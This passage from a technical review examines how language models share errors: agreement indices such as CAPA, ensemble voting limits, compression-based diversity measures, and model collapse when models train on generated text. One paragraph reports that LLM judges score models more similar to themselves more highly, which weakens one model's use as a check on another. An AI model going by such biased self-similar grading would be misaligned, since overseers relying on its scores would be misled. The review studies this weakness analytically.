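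Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the rate was 99.87%, so an operator who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing. Neither company has publicly stated a link between the models.

Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option on a four-option question attracts 80% of the models that err, and the other two attract 10% each. Two models that err independently would then pick the same wrong option 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the Helm average. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the questions rather than from anything particular models have in common. A vote fails in either case, but the cause matters to an operator choosing members, because replacing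 one model with another helps only if the shared errors are specific to that pair.

### Correcting for chance and accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed an index called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to compare models of different accuracy. For questions with K options, it works as follows:

1. Find the observed agreement, which is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each answer is drawn from the model's own probabilities.
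2. Find each model's average probability for the correct option, p₁ and p₂. Independent models would agree on the correct option with probability p₁p₂ and on a wrong one with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(K − 1). The sum is the expected agreement.
3. Compute (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models would, and positive when they agree more. Suppose two models agree on 75% of four-option questions. If both are 80% accurate, the expected agreement is 65.3% and CAPA is 0.28. If both are 50% accurate, the expected agreement is 33.3% and CAPA is 0.63. Unlike the kappa described earlier, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. But it assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so it also rises when some wrong options are more plausible than others.

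Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether better models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern and estimated its size with a regression. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies picked the same wrong option on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. For two models one standard deviation above average, this rose to about 74%. Sharing a company added only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, accuracy mattered less (40% for average models, 45% for the more accurate ones), while sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8. Buying models from several companies therefore gives some protection,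 but less than the number of companies suggests.

Nobody has established why accurate models make similar errors. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason. The trend with accuracy was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and better models may choose them more often. Neither index accounts for this. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because accurate models that agreed on the true answer would be marked as making the same error. Because the trend comes from comparing different models, it does not show that any particular pair became more alike over time.

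Shared errors do the most harm when one model checks another. Suppose that a judge with 80% accuracy grades a model with 60% accuracy by comparing the model's answers with its own, and that both are right on 55% of questions and both wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong option on a third of their joint errors, the judge gives the model a score of 60%, its true accuracy. If they match on 60% of those errors, the score rises to 64%. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on free-text answers from 39 models. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

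### People and questions that every model fails

Unlike errors on a leaderboard, a deployed model's errors affect people. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level analysis of deployed machine learning reveals homogeneous outcomes*, therefore studied all the models deployed for a task together, and the people whom every one of them fails.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job description, the figure would be 75%. Some applicants may be unsuitable, and good models should agree about them, so the 20% may not all be error.

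In another simulation, each firm could hire one person. Among the markets that used language models, firms most often hired the applicants with the best human ratings when they used the latest model from each AI company. These models were more alike than a random selection, but they were also more accurate, which evidently mattered more.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, an unreviewed preprint by an author at a company, puts the same idea into a formula. Let β be the share of questions that every member gets wrong. If a system always outputs one of its members' answers, as votes and routers do, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. The most it can gain over its best member is that member's error rate minus β. Chen calls this a co-failure ceiling, and measured it on up to 67 models from 21 providers:

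| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong (95% interval) | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 5.2% (3.0% to 8.1%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% (2.6% to 17.6%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% (at most about 3%) | 84.6% | 100% |

At least one model answered each science question correctly, which puts the ceiling at 100%, but the multiple-choice format explains much of this result. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question would be less than one in a million. Chen asked the models 79 of the science questions again without the options, and five language models graded the answers. For ten of the 79 (12.7%), no model gave a correct answer. A 100% ceiling on a multiple-choice benchmark may therefore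 depend partly on lucky guesses, which no router could learn to predict.

Even a high ceiling on accuracy is hard to reach. Chen tried four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best router scored 90.6% and the best single model 90.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Another router, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

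### Why pairs are not enough

The earlier ten-item example showed that votes can differ in accuracy even when every pair of members has the same two-by-two table. Chen points out that, for three or more models, correlations between pairs can't determine β either. In the following arrangements, each of three models is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, just as if their errors were independent:

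| How the errors fall | All three wrong | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three models err independently | 12.5% | 50% |
| Each question defeats either two models or none | 0% | 75% |
| Each question defeats either one model or all three | 25% | 25% |

The arrangement with the highest ceiling has the worst vote. The reason is a simple count. A question that exactly two models miss contains one pair that is wrong together, and a question that all three miss contains three such pairs. For any three models, this gives:

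vote error = 3 × double-fault rate − 2 × share that all three get wrong

β limits a router directly, but a three-model vote already fails when two members are wrong, so the double-fault rate matters more to it.

Chen also measured how much pairwise correlations understate joint failure. A standard statistical model fitted to these correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics questions. The actual figure was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). The ratio was 1.0 for two models, which have no dependence beyond their pairwise correlation, and grew as Chen added more models. It would grow this way if a few questions were too hard for every model, like the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's proof. However, the mathematics result rests on only 17 questions.

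Chen corrected a first version of the analysis, which used the wrong kind of correlation and put the ratio at 32. An early grading program had also misread long answers, which changed one model's accuracy by 26 points and the average model's by 5. Mistakes like these would distort any index based on right and wrong answers.

### The capability confound

The studies above measure shared errors but do not test whether an index of those errors can predict how well an ensemble will perform. Donghwan Kim (not the Kim of the 2025 study) tested this in an unreviewed preprint from July 2026. Kim gave 30 language models 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, kept the 356 for which every model gave a readable answer, and formed all 31,900 possible ensembles of two, three or four models. Kim compared five diversity measures with the gain from majority voting, and repeated the analysis with 29 models on another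 benchmark, TruthfulQA.

Voting beat the best member in only 9.98% of the 4,060 three-model ensembles. Choosing the best member on the same questions used for the comparison favours whichever model was lucky on them, so Kim also chose it on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The vote then won in 18.71% of ensembles. A perfect router would have beaten the best member in every ensemble, so the models did have different strengths, but voting mostly failed to use them.

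The table shows how the five measures relate to accuracy and to the gain in ensembles of three. The second column gives the share of the variation in each measure's ranking explained by the best member's accuracy and the mean accuracy together. The last column gives the correlation that remains after controlling for both.

| Measure | Explained by accuracy | Correlation with gain | Correlation after control |
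|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity (at least one of a pair wrong) | 98.9% | −0.650 | +0.339 |
| Disagreement | 92.2% | −0.667 | +0.292 |
| Double-fault rate | 85.7% | −0.449 | −0.432 |
| Jaccard overlap of errors | 56.4% | +0.537 | −0.226 |
| Focal diversity | 45.2% | −0.537 | +0.049 |

The capability confound explains the third column better than the face-value reading that disagreement harms a vote and overlapping errors help it. An ensemble whose members have accuracies of 84%, 60% and 55% will usually show more disagreement than one at 84%, 83% and 82%, because its weak members miss many questions that the strong one gets right. The weak members can also outvote the strong one, making the vote less accurate than the strong one alone. The gap in accuracy causes both the disagreement and the loss from voting, so neither has to cause the other.

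Once Kim held the best and mean accuracy fixed, four of the five correlations changed sign. This does not show that disagreement helps, because accuracy explains 92.2% of the variation in the disagreement ranking, and the positive correlation rests on the remaining 7.8%. For strict diversity, only 1.1% remains, and its correlation fell from +0.339 to +0.092 when Kim allowed for a curved relation with accuracy. Because the result depends so much on the form of the control, it is weak evidence for any effect of diversity.

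The 92.2% means that an operator can work out an ensemble's rank on disagreement almost entirely from its members' accuracy. If the same relation held over time, charting disagreement would add little to charting accuracy. Even if disagreement were used in place of accuracy when labels are missing, it would warn of weak members, not of lost variety.

The double-fault rate was the only measure in the table that kept its sign. Kim considers the direction unsurprising, since a vote can't correct errors that most members share. The formula above for three-model votes gives the exact relationship. It may also explain why the share of questions that all members get wrong correlated much more weakly with the gain (−0.101). At a given double-fault rate, the more questions all three models miss, the fewer there are on which two wrong models outvote a correct one.

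To test the double-fault rate more fairly, Kim measured it on half of the questions and used it to predict which ensembles' votes would beat their best member on the other half. It ranked a winning ensemble above a losing one 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim did not control for accuracy in this test, so even this small success may partly reflect the members' capability.

Kim states the limits of the audit openly:

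- The correlation for the double-fault rate ranged from about −0.18 to −0.57, depending on the questions and models. On hard questions it was only about −0.2, and among nine models of Chinese origin it was close to zero.
- The 144 discarded questions were harder than the rest, with an average accuracy of 66% compared with 79%, and produced more disagreement.
- The ensembles reuse the same 30 models, so 31,900 of them contain far less information than the number suggests.
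- The analysis was exploratory, used only multiple-choice questions and simple votes, and can't establish causes.

In ensembles of four, focal diversity also kept its sign. The double-fault rate was the most stable measure in the audit, but for ensembles of this size, its range included zero when Kim resampled the models.

### Comparing models of similar accuracy

Choosing members of similar accuracy also addresses the confound. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the 15-model pool without matching their accuracy. On average, the groups' votes scored 10 points below their best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. Chen then selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, and compared mixed groups with repeated answers from the best model. The error correlation was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models.

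With three answers on each side of the comparison, the mixed groups were 2.7 points more accurate on average. The advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 splits of the data. On mathematics questions, it was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. These results support the claim that diversity helps a combination beat its members when their quality is similar. They aren't evidence about robustness, because all the questions came from the same benchmark.

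*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, builds accuracy into the diversity index. The gain from combining models is the share of questions that the combination changes from wrong to right minus the share that it changes from right to wrong, and Ali derives a formula to predict this difference. The ordinary correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers explained at most 9% of the variation in the gain. When adjusted for accuracy, the correlation explained 67% on SuperGPQA, the benchmark Ali used to set the formula's coefficients.

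The full formula also uses the gap between the two models' accuracies and their collective accuracy. Ali fixed its coefficients without using the science benchmark or the forensic tasks, on which its predictions had rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.84 with the actual gain. This is a stronger test than fitting and checking a formula on the same questions. But accuracy enters the formula in three places, so these results don't show that diversity alone predicts the gain. An operator also needs labelled answers to compute the formula.

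### Predicting shared errors from unrelated text

An index that needs no labels would be more useful for monitoring. One candidate is the similarity of models' answers to open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this with embeddings and, according to Tieman and Markou, found substantial similarity both between different models and among repeated answers from the same model. Tieman and Markou's own figures, from a September 2026 preprint that is also unreviewed, are consistent with this. The average distance in meaning between two models' answers ranged from 0.16 to 0.39, while the distance among one model's answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.13 to 0.27. Some pairs of models therefore differ no more than repeated answers from a single model can.

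As described at the start, these differences in meaning barely predicted which models would fail together. Tieman and Markou's alternative is compression distance. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its regularities, so two texts with the same regularities take up less space together than separately:

compression distance = (size of both together − smaller size)/larger size

If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is 0.6. If they shared nothing, they would compress to 900 bytes together, and their distance would be 1. Two copies of the same text have a distance close to 0, because the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size.

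This distance also depends on how often each character occurs, so two models could seem different merely because one uses more bullet points. Tieman and Markou corrected for this in three steps:

1. They shuffled the bytes of each answer 20 times, which preserves the frequencies and destroys the order.
2. For each prompt, they used the distances between shuffled answers to predict the distances between the real ones.
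3. They kept the difference between the real and predicted distances, and averaged it over 100 prompts.

The 38 models had each produced up to 50 answers per prompt, about 190,000 in total. On the ten unrelated benchmarks, each model answered every question five times, giving 25 pairings of answers per question for each pair of models. The measure was how often both models gave the same wrong answer, counting only pairings in which at least one answer was wrong.

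Their correction for chance is stricter than CAPA's. For each question, they used the errors of the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time, and wrong answers from other models match 60% of the time. If the two models were independent, both would be wrong in a quarter of the answer pairs that contain an error, and they would give the same wrong answer in 15% of those pairs. If they actually give the same wrong answer in 25%, their corrected score is (0.25 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or about 0.12.

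The table gives the average correlation of each distance with this score. A negative number means that models further apart share fewer errors.

| Distance between the models' answers | Controlling for accuracy | Controlling also for the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression distance, uncorrected | +0.101 | – |
| Compression distance, shuffled answers | +0.150 | – |
| Compression distance, corrected for shuffling | −0.148 | −0.216 |
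| Distance in meaning | −0.019 | +0.160 |

With the shuffling control, and with accuracy and meaning held fixed, models whose texts differed more shared fewer errors. The correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Without the shuffling control, an operator would have concluded that these models shared more errors.

The effect is small, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. When Tieman and Markou estimated the uncertainty separately for each benchmark by resampling the models, only four of the ten intervals excluded zero. The narrower interval for the average was calculated as if the benchmarks were ten separate results, but the same 38 models produced all of them.

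The correlation also depends on how accuracy is controlled for. It almost disappeared with a straight-line control (−0.026), but was −0.110 with a curved control and −0.143 with a rank-based one. The researchers argue that ranks suit the data best, but some of the capability confound could remain. They also haven't tested whether choosing models that are further apart improves an ensemble.

Predicting errors across tasks is still an advance on the earlier tests. Diversity and error measured on the same answers can be related by arithmetic, as the double-fault rate and the vote are. This study measured diversity on open-ended writing and errors on separate benchmark questions, so shared answers could not have created the link. To help choose ensemble members, an operator could compare candidate models on ordinary text before having labels for the task, though the study's accuracy controls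 did need labels.

But the index's ability to predict shared errors across tasks does not show that it can predict them over time, because Tieman and Markou compared 703 pairs of models at one stage of their development and did not follow any pair as its models changed. The same correlation could arise if texts and errors become alike at the same time, or if the errors converge first, and in neither case would the index give advance warning. Only repeated measurements could tell these cases apart, for example as developers train new versions on text that other models wrote.

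## Diversity when models are trained on model output

When developers train a language model on text that other models wrote, a loss of variety in one generation can carry over to the next. Researchers can repeat this process in experiments and measure the models after every round, whereas comparisons of existing models lack such repeated measurements. These experiments should therefore be a good place to see whether diversity falls before quality does.

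### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its outputs have little in common with those data and often vary much less.

Sampling alone can cause both. Suppose each model perfectly learns the share of each type in its training data, then produces 100 outputs on which the next model is trained. At first, one type has a 50% share and fifty rare types have 1% each. Each rare type has a 37% chance of being absent from the first 100 outputs, and once absent, it can never return. The number of types therefore falls from 51 to about 33 in one generation.

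The chance that two random outputs are of different types falls much more slowly. Two outputs of the new model trace back to the same training example with probability 1/100. Otherwise they differ as often as two outputs of the old model did. The chance that they differ therefore shrinks by 1% per generation on average, from 0.745 to 0.738 in the first generation, and takes about 69 generations to halve.

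How quickly diversity disappears depends on the amount of data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time until a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. If each generation re-estimates a bell curve from n samples, the spread disappears after roughly n generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the spread must eventually disappear even if each estimate of the variance is right on average, because the errors multiply. If one generation overestimates the variance by 50% and the next underestimates it by 50%, the result is 75% of the original.

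Real models add two further sources of error. A network may be unable to represent the true pattern in the data, and its training procedure may not find the best fit. Because of these errors, collapse can add mistakes to the data as well as remove information from it.

### What the original experiment measured

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on a collection of Wikipedia articles called Wikitext2. They then gave the model blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had it write the next 64, and trained the next model on the results. They generated the text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step. Beam search favours common phrasing, so it probably removes some variety by itself.

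The measure of quality was perplexity on real text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on real text had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Models then trained on generated text lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either the size of the rise or its start and end. The damage was minor if every generation also saw a random 10% of the original data. Without that data, the generation 9 model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

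The article's main text gives perplexity for each generation but no diversity index, so it can't show whether diversity fell first. The two stages don't settle this either, because losing rare cases and losing variance are both losses of diversity. The nearest evidence comes from scoring each generation's text with the first model. Over the generations, the first model assigned very high probability to more of the text, but there was also a growing tail of errors that it would almost never have produced.

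*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes one diversity index falling before another. The average number of character edits needed to turn one output into another, adjusted for length, was already falling while the number of unique outputs was still stable. The number of unique outputs then dropped to very few within five generations. The order was reversed in the sampling example, where the count of types fell first, so no index reliably falls first in every system.

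### What counts as collapse, and what real data can do

Researchers have no agreed definition of model collapse, as Hodel and West note in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, citing a critique by Schaeffer and colleagues. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines "total collapse" as convergence to a single token. By that definition, the loss of rare words could be an early warning. But Shumailov and colleagues call this loss early model collapse, so by their definition an index of rare words measures collapse itself. To test whether a loss of diversity gives early warning, researchers need a separate measure of quality, such as perplexity on real text.

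Papers also disagree about how common collapse will be in practice. In the simplest experiments, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* treats this as a worst case that is unlikely in real applications. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) examines what happens when developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), this prevents collapse. Mixing the original data with output from only the latest model also avoids collapse if the share of generated data is small.

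Experiments that add some real data in every round have had different results. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), language models trained with no real data lost almost all their diversity, and their perplexity steadily worsened. With even a modest inflow of real text, diversity largely survived and perplexity kept improving. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, fresh data slowed the loss of diversity but did not stop it, and the paper predicts that diversity will reach zero if the loop runs long enough. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so both results could hold.

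Variety can fall without a loss of quality. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* analyses linear networks that learn from one another's output, and predicts that they can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset instead of degrading. These networks are far simpler than language models.

### One dataset, several models

Most of these experiments follow a single model, but in reality several models write text that ends up in one another's training data, often without anyone intending it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that researchers have rarely studied the long-term effects. Hodel and West did so by asking whether it is better to train one model on all the data or several models on parts of it. Their procedure was as follows:

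1. Start with identical copies of a small pre-trained model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2.
2. Divide about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random into equal parts, and fine-tune each copy on one part.
3. Have each model continue the passages in its own part, using beam search.
4. Pool and shuffle all the generated text, divide it equally among the models, and train them on it.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, measuring each model's perplexity on the same real test text and averaging over the models.

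The main experiment used 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. Some variations also included 8.

| Models | Real tokens for each model at the start | Perplexity over the ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | Lowest at first, then rises quickly |
| 2 | 400,000 | Low at first, then rises quickly |
| 4 | 200,000 | Lowest on average over all ten rounds |
| 16 | 50,000 | High at first, then improves |

A single model had the best average only over the first three rounds with OPT-125m, and only over the first two with GPT-2. Over ten rounds, four models did best. When Hodel and West extended the OPT-125m experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. It also rose with model size, and for a version of OPT with 350 million parameters, 16 models had the best ten-round average.

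These results reflect a trade-off between collapse and over-division. Sixteen models perform poorly at first because each was trained on only a sixteenth of the real text. A single model starts well but then trains only on its own output, which can't correct its mistakes. Hodel and West suggest that training data help when they are closer to the truth than the model is. A model's own output rarely meets this condition, but output from a model trained on different articles may. Dividing the generated text among more models also means each trains on less of it, which helps once the text is bad enough to do harm.

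Hodel and West tested simpler explanations in further experiments. Reducing the data for a single model did not prevent the decline, and neither did adding a second model trained on the same data. Pairing an OPT model with a GPT-2 model gave lower perplexity than pairing two models of the same kind. Differences between the models therefore seem to matter, not just their number. But overfitting contributed to the decline, so not all of it came from a loss of diversity.

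Hodel and West averaged the members' perplexities instead of combining their predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how well an ensemble would perform. Sixteen weak models might do much better together than their average perplexity suggests. Dividing the data too finely also isn't quite the same as siloing, because the parts were random and the models began with too little data rather than with different specialities.

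The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of early warning, because Hodel and West's diversity index is the number of models and would not change if the models converged. In their results, the spread of perplexities across text passages narrowed in every ecosystem between the first round and the last, while the index stayed at 1, 2, 4 or 16.

By contrast, an index that accounts for similarity would fall as the models became more alike. With Leinster and Cobbold's formula, sixteen equally weighted models have an effective number of 1.9 if every pair has a similarity of 0.5, and 1.1 if the similarity rises to 0.9. Hodel and West propose monitoring model similarity as an early warning of hidden collapse, but they did not test whether it changes before perplexity does.

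### A reported lead time of two generations

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found one study that measures diversity in every generation and reports a lead time. In the unreviewed preprint *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on a growing share of their own output, using short children's stories. The diversity index was the entropy of the models' next-token probabilities, averaged over 2,000 fixed prompts. Zhang counted a warning when entropy fell below half its starting value, and a collapse when perplexity exceeded five times its lowest value so far and never recovered.

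In all five runs, the warning preceded the collapse. The median generation was 4 for the warning and 6 for the collapse. Zhang also found that responding earlier worked better. In one run, a short period of training with 0.5% real text lowered perplexity to 57 when it began from generation 4, to 92 from generation 6, and to 124 from generation 8.

However, the lead depends heavily on the two thresholds. Entropy only had to halve, while perplexity had to increase fivefold. Zhang also let a second signal, based on changes in the model's internal representations, set the warning date when entropy alone was ambiguous. Zhang lists GPT-2's results on Wikipedia text for each generation, so readers can try other thresholds.

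| Generation | Collapsing run: entropy | Collapsing run: perplexity | Run with 10% real text: entropy | Run with 10% real text: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

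In the collapsing run, entropy fell below half its starting value (1.74) in generation 4. Perplexity passed five times its minimum in generation 7, so under Zhang's rules entropy gave the warning three generations earlier. But perplexity had started to rise in generation 3 and was more than double its minimum by generation 4. A perplexity alarm set at twice the minimum would have gone off just as early as the entropy alarm.

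A warning based on perplexity doubling would also have been more reliable than the entropy warning. In the run with 10% real text, entropy fell below the warning threshold in generation 2, two generations earlier than in the run that collapsed. This would have been a false alarm, because the run never collapsed and its final perplexity was slightly better than its starting value. Perplexity never came close to doubling. These are single runs, and the doubling rule was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new runs, as do Zhang's thresholds.

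The strongest evidence in Zhang's favour is that entropy started to fall while perplexity was still improving. But successful learning also lowers entropy, because a model that has learned more about a kind of text is less uncertain about what comes next. In a third GPT-2 run, Zhang used entropy to regulate the share of generated text, and entropy fell to 2.63 by generation 3. The collapsing run had almost the same entropy one generation before its perplexity began to rise, but perplexity in the regulated run kept improving, to about 20.

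Zhang's regulator also allows a test of whether the signal is useful in practice. On the children's stories, it kept perplexity at 11.9 while using 27% generated text on average. A fixed share of 27% did slightly better, with a perplexity of 10.9. Zhang points out that nobody would have known the right share in advance, and that a regulator could adapt if conditions changed. Such adaptation is possible, but the experiment did not test it because conditions stayed the same.

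### When diversity rises as quality falls

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, shows that an operator may not know whether to watch for a rise or a fall in diversity. Srivastava trained GPT-2 models on their own output for nine generations at different sampling temperatures. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable, and a temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. Some runs also used truncation, which excludes the least probable tokens. The table compares generation 9 with generation 0. Collision entropy is the logarithm of the Hill number with q = 2, so it rises when two randomly chosen words are less likely to be the same.

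| How the training text was sampled | Number of different words | Collision entropy (bits) | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9 | −87% | −0.89 | 7.8 times as high |
| Temperature 1 | −43% | +0.94 | 3.8 times as high |
| Temperature 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 | 8.1 times as high |
| Temperature 1, with truncation | −95% | −1.22 | 22.4 times as high |

Quality fell in all four rows, but diversity fell by both indices in only two of them and rose by both in another. At temperature 1 the two indices conflicted, because the models lost many rare words but also used common ones less. The share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%. The ten most common words accounted for the whole rise in collision entropy, and an alarm for falling entropy would have missed this run.

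Sample length can also reverse the result. At temperature 1, generation 9 used more different words than generation 0 in samples of up to 1,000 words, but fewer in samples of 8,000 words or more. The share of different words within 100-word passages rose from 0.746 to 0.841, even though the overall vocabulary had shrunk. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports a similar rise, along with a decay of deeper sentence structure. An operator who checks short samples could therefore mistake a shrinking vocabulary for a growing one.

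Srivastava tried an alarm that responds when the number of words and the dominance of the most common word both change, whether in conflicting ways or in the same direction. It caught all 95 runs whose perplexity had at least doubled. But it also flagged all three runs trained on human text, although their perplexity had improved by 40%. Learning a new style also changes word frequencies, and the alarm could not distinguish this from damage.

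Comparing a model with a similar one trained on real text would help separate the two. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes such a control. By generation 5, Pythia-160M's perplexity was 2.13 times that of its control, and Gemma-2-2B's was 1.46 times that of its control. An operator could compare diversity in the same way if the cost of training a second model were acceptable.

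On 660 text samples from 16 settings, the size of the change in vocabulary, ignoring its direction, distinguished damaged models from undamaged ones with a score of 0.970, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The generation number alone scored 0.908, so most of the index's success could come from later generations usually being worse. Srivastava used each sample to judge whether a model was already damaged, not whether it would be damaged later.

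Technical settings can also cause a sudden loss of diversity. In *Break Step* (2026), seven models from five families lost variety quickly when every generation reused the same sequence of random numbers. All seven kept it when the random numbers were independent. A diversity alarm would have helped find this fault, but the results may have little bearing on systems without it. Independent random numbers also didn't guarantee quality, since one model, Granite-3.3-2B, became incoherent in generation 2 of a run that used them.

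### Is there no warning of a sudden collapse?

If collapse is abrupt, even frequent measurements may come too late. *Entropy Collapse* claims that entropy gives no advance notice. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by Truong Xuan Khanh and Truong Quynh Hoa of Clevix, a private company in Hanoi, but its mathematical model is simple enough to check.

The model describes the shares of N types of output. In each round, it raises every share to the power α and rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes common types more common if α is above 1. It then replaces a fraction β of the total with new material, divided equally among all types. For self-training, α is 1 divided by the sampling temperature, and β represents the data from outside. If amplification is weak enough, the system returns to equal shares after a disturbance. The effect of a small disturbance follows in three steps:

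1. Suppose a type's share is above average by a small fraction δ, so that it is (1 + δ)/N.
2. Raising it to the power α turns 1 + δ into approximately 1 + αδ.
3. Mixing in new material shrinks the deviation by a factor of 1 − β.

Each round therefore multiplies the deviation by (1 − β)α, so the deviation fades if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Khanh and Hoa use the same factor to derive their threshold, α = 1/(1 − β), which is about 1.003 for β = 0.003. Just above this threshold, with 50 types, one type's share jumps to 82% and entropy falls from 3.91 to 1.18.

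But the factor approaches 1 as α approaches the threshold, so disturbances fade more and more slowly. This is critical slowing down, which Khanh and Hoa say is absent. The table shows the size of the effect for β = 0.003. The last column assumes that small random disturbances of equal size occur in every round, and gives the variance of the deviations as a multiple of the variance that a single round adds.

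| α | (1 − β)α | Rounds until a disturbance shrinks to 37% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.798 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.947 | 18 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.987 | 77 | 39 |
| 1.00 | 0.997 | 333 | 167 |

Recovery times grow without limit as α approaches the threshold. Khanh and Hoa write that they "remain finite" up to the threshold, which is true at any α below it. Slowing down can also precede a sudden jump, because it depends on the original state gradually losing its stability, as it does in their model. The system jumps because it then has no other stable state nearby. Khanh and Hoa argue that slowing down requires a gradual transition, but they accept it as a warning of the fold bifurcation, a kind of ecosystem tipping point that also ends in a jump.

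Their neural-network experiments don't contradict this. They measured where collapse occurs, how large the jump is, and how quickly the model collapses beyond the threshold, using a tiny language model with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. To test the no-warning claim, they would have needed to disturb the model below the threshold and measure how quickly it recovered.

Even so, entropy may be a poor gauge. It is highest when all types have equal shares, and it changes little near that maximum. If δ is a type's fractional deviation from its equal share, small deviations lower entropy by about half the average of δ². For example, if half of the 50 types are 10% above their equal share and the other half are 10% below, entropy falls by only 0.005, from 3.912 to 3.907. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, chance alone makes the measured entropy vary by about that much. An operator would do better to track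 the shares of individual types, which change in proportion to δ rather than δ².

A large disturbance could also cause a collapse before the slowing is very noticeable. In their tiny language model, Khanh and Hoa found that the diverse and collapsed states were both stable between 0.97 and 1.00 times the threshold. At 0.97, a small disturbance fades in about 33 rounds, so some slowing would already be present, but a large enough disturbance might push the system into the collapsed state without further warning.

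A system that starts beyond the threshold can't be observed approaching it. Khanh and Hoa place Shumailov and colleagues' experiment beyond the threshold, at 1.06 to 1.36 times its value, though the ranges they give (temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9 and β from 0.05 to 0.10) imply that the lower end should be 1.00. The calculation is uncertain because Shumailov and colleagues' main text describes beam search and mentions neither setting. The general point is still sound, because most self-training experiments keep their settings fixed and may be unstable from the first generation.

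In that situation, the warning sign would be deviations that grow, instead of ones that recover slowly. If each round multiplies deviations by 1.2, a deviation of 1% takes about 13 rounds to reach 10%, and entropy falls by only about 0.005 over those rounds. Someone who watched only entropy would see almost no change and then a steep drop, while the share of the growing type would have risen steadily.

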